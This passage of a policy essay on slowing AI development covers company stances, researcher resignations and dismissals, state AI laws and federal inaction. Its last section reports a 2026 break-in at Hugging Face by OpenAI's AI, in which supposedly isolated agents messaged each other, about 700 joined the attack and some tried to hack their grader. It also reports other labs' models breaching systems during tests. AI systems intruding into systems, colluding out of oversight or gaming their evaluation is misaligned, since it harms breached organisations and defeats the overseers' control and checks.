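Another possible test is whether a company supports binding rules, because one that was using its rivals as an excuse would probably resist rules that applied to all of them. Amodei has proposed compulsory testing, a legal limit on how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones, and a government power to block dangerous models. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas. AI Central suspects that large companies support safety rules because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors cannot. That could explain support for audits, but it is a less convincing explanation for supporting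 the limit on using new models, which would most restrict the companies with the best ones.

### What acting costs researchers

Employees of AI companies can resign, complain or sign a letter. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae found almost the same diagnosis in the first essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, except that Amodei did not promise to slow down alone. Coxon's resignation attracted a lot of attention, but it did not stop Anthropic from training models. A worried researcher who leaves gives up a salary and any influence inside the company, and someone less worried may take the job.

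Signing the July letter required much less sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the signatories asked the American government only to help develop ways of slowing AI later, without calling for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz thinks this wording is why so many people could sign. Only a handful of people resigned, compared with 1,224 who signed, but most of the signatories may still have been sincere, since they could reasonably have thought they would do more good by staying.

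OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he did it. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow may say less. Their silence would then look like agreement, much as the seated students' calm did in the smoke experiment.

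### State laws and federal inaction

Governments can make every competitor in their territory follow the same rule, which no single company can do. Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the laws' main requirements.

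| State | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

These laws could make it easier to see what companies are doing, but they do not limit how fast companies develop AI. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is trivial for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in a share sale in November. Mowshowitz also worries that companies can satisfy such laws on paper. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one that it actually uses.

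State lawmakers seem to have taken the danger seriously enough to act, but they cannot negotiate with China, and Congress could override their laws. The federal government has those powers but has not used them to slow AI development. Hours before the accord was announced, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and that the United States was "leading by a lot". Disbelief in the danger explains the federal government's inaction better than a lack of power does. If anything, a large lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down. Trump may also believe there is some danger but think the benefits outweigh it.

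Other obstacles would remain under a more worried president. One is the slowness of political institutions, which Amodei compares in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Another is that officials depend on AI companies for evidence. When METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic was progressing, Anthropic removed the most important data because it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic may have had a good commercial reason, but an official who doubted the finding had no way to check it, and such a lack of information helps to sustain disbelief.

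### The Hugging Face break-in as a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI have hoped for a warning shot, a limited incident that convinces the world that a much larger one is possible. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best test of that hope so far. In July 2026, the company detected an intruder in its data processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own AI had broken in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. They had also tried to hack the system grading them.

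The break-in got more attention than years of talk about extinction. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says it reached a public already angry about data centres, and the two concerns combined. Left-wing politicians and conservative broadcasters took up AI safety at about the same time. PauseAI's London marches grew from about 300 people in February to roughly 1,000 in November, though they had been growing before the break-in.

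Companies and officials took some steps that were clearly a response to the break-in. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and the accord specifically mentions models that hack into other systems. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

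It is less clear that the break-in caused the other changes. AI progress was also speeding up, which was Amodei's other reason, and he said no incident had prompted the training delay. California's law was already in force, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July. The Reuters/Ipsos polls found little change in Americans' general attitudes toward AI between August and September, but the August poll came after OpenAI's announcement, so the polls may have missed an earlier shift.

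People could also interpret the incident differently. Amodei admits that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI companies are on course to lose control of their systems. If they think a break-in like this is 80% likely in that case and 40% likely otherwise, because even controllable AI will sometimes exploit careless security, the news should raise their estimate to about 18% (0.08 / 0.44). Someone who thinks careless security makes such a break-in equally likely either way should not change their estimate. They might reasonably want better security but see no reason to slow down.

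Repeated incidents could make people more worried or less. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Each disclosure made it harder to blame one careless company. But none of the break-ins caused a disaster, and people who hear of several harmless ones may expect the next to be harmless too, as New Orleans residents did after riding out earlier hurricanes. In Britain, an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions led the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to call for urgent regulation. If governments respond only to damage that has already happened, preventing a catastrophe depends on an earlier incident that alarms them while there is still time to act.
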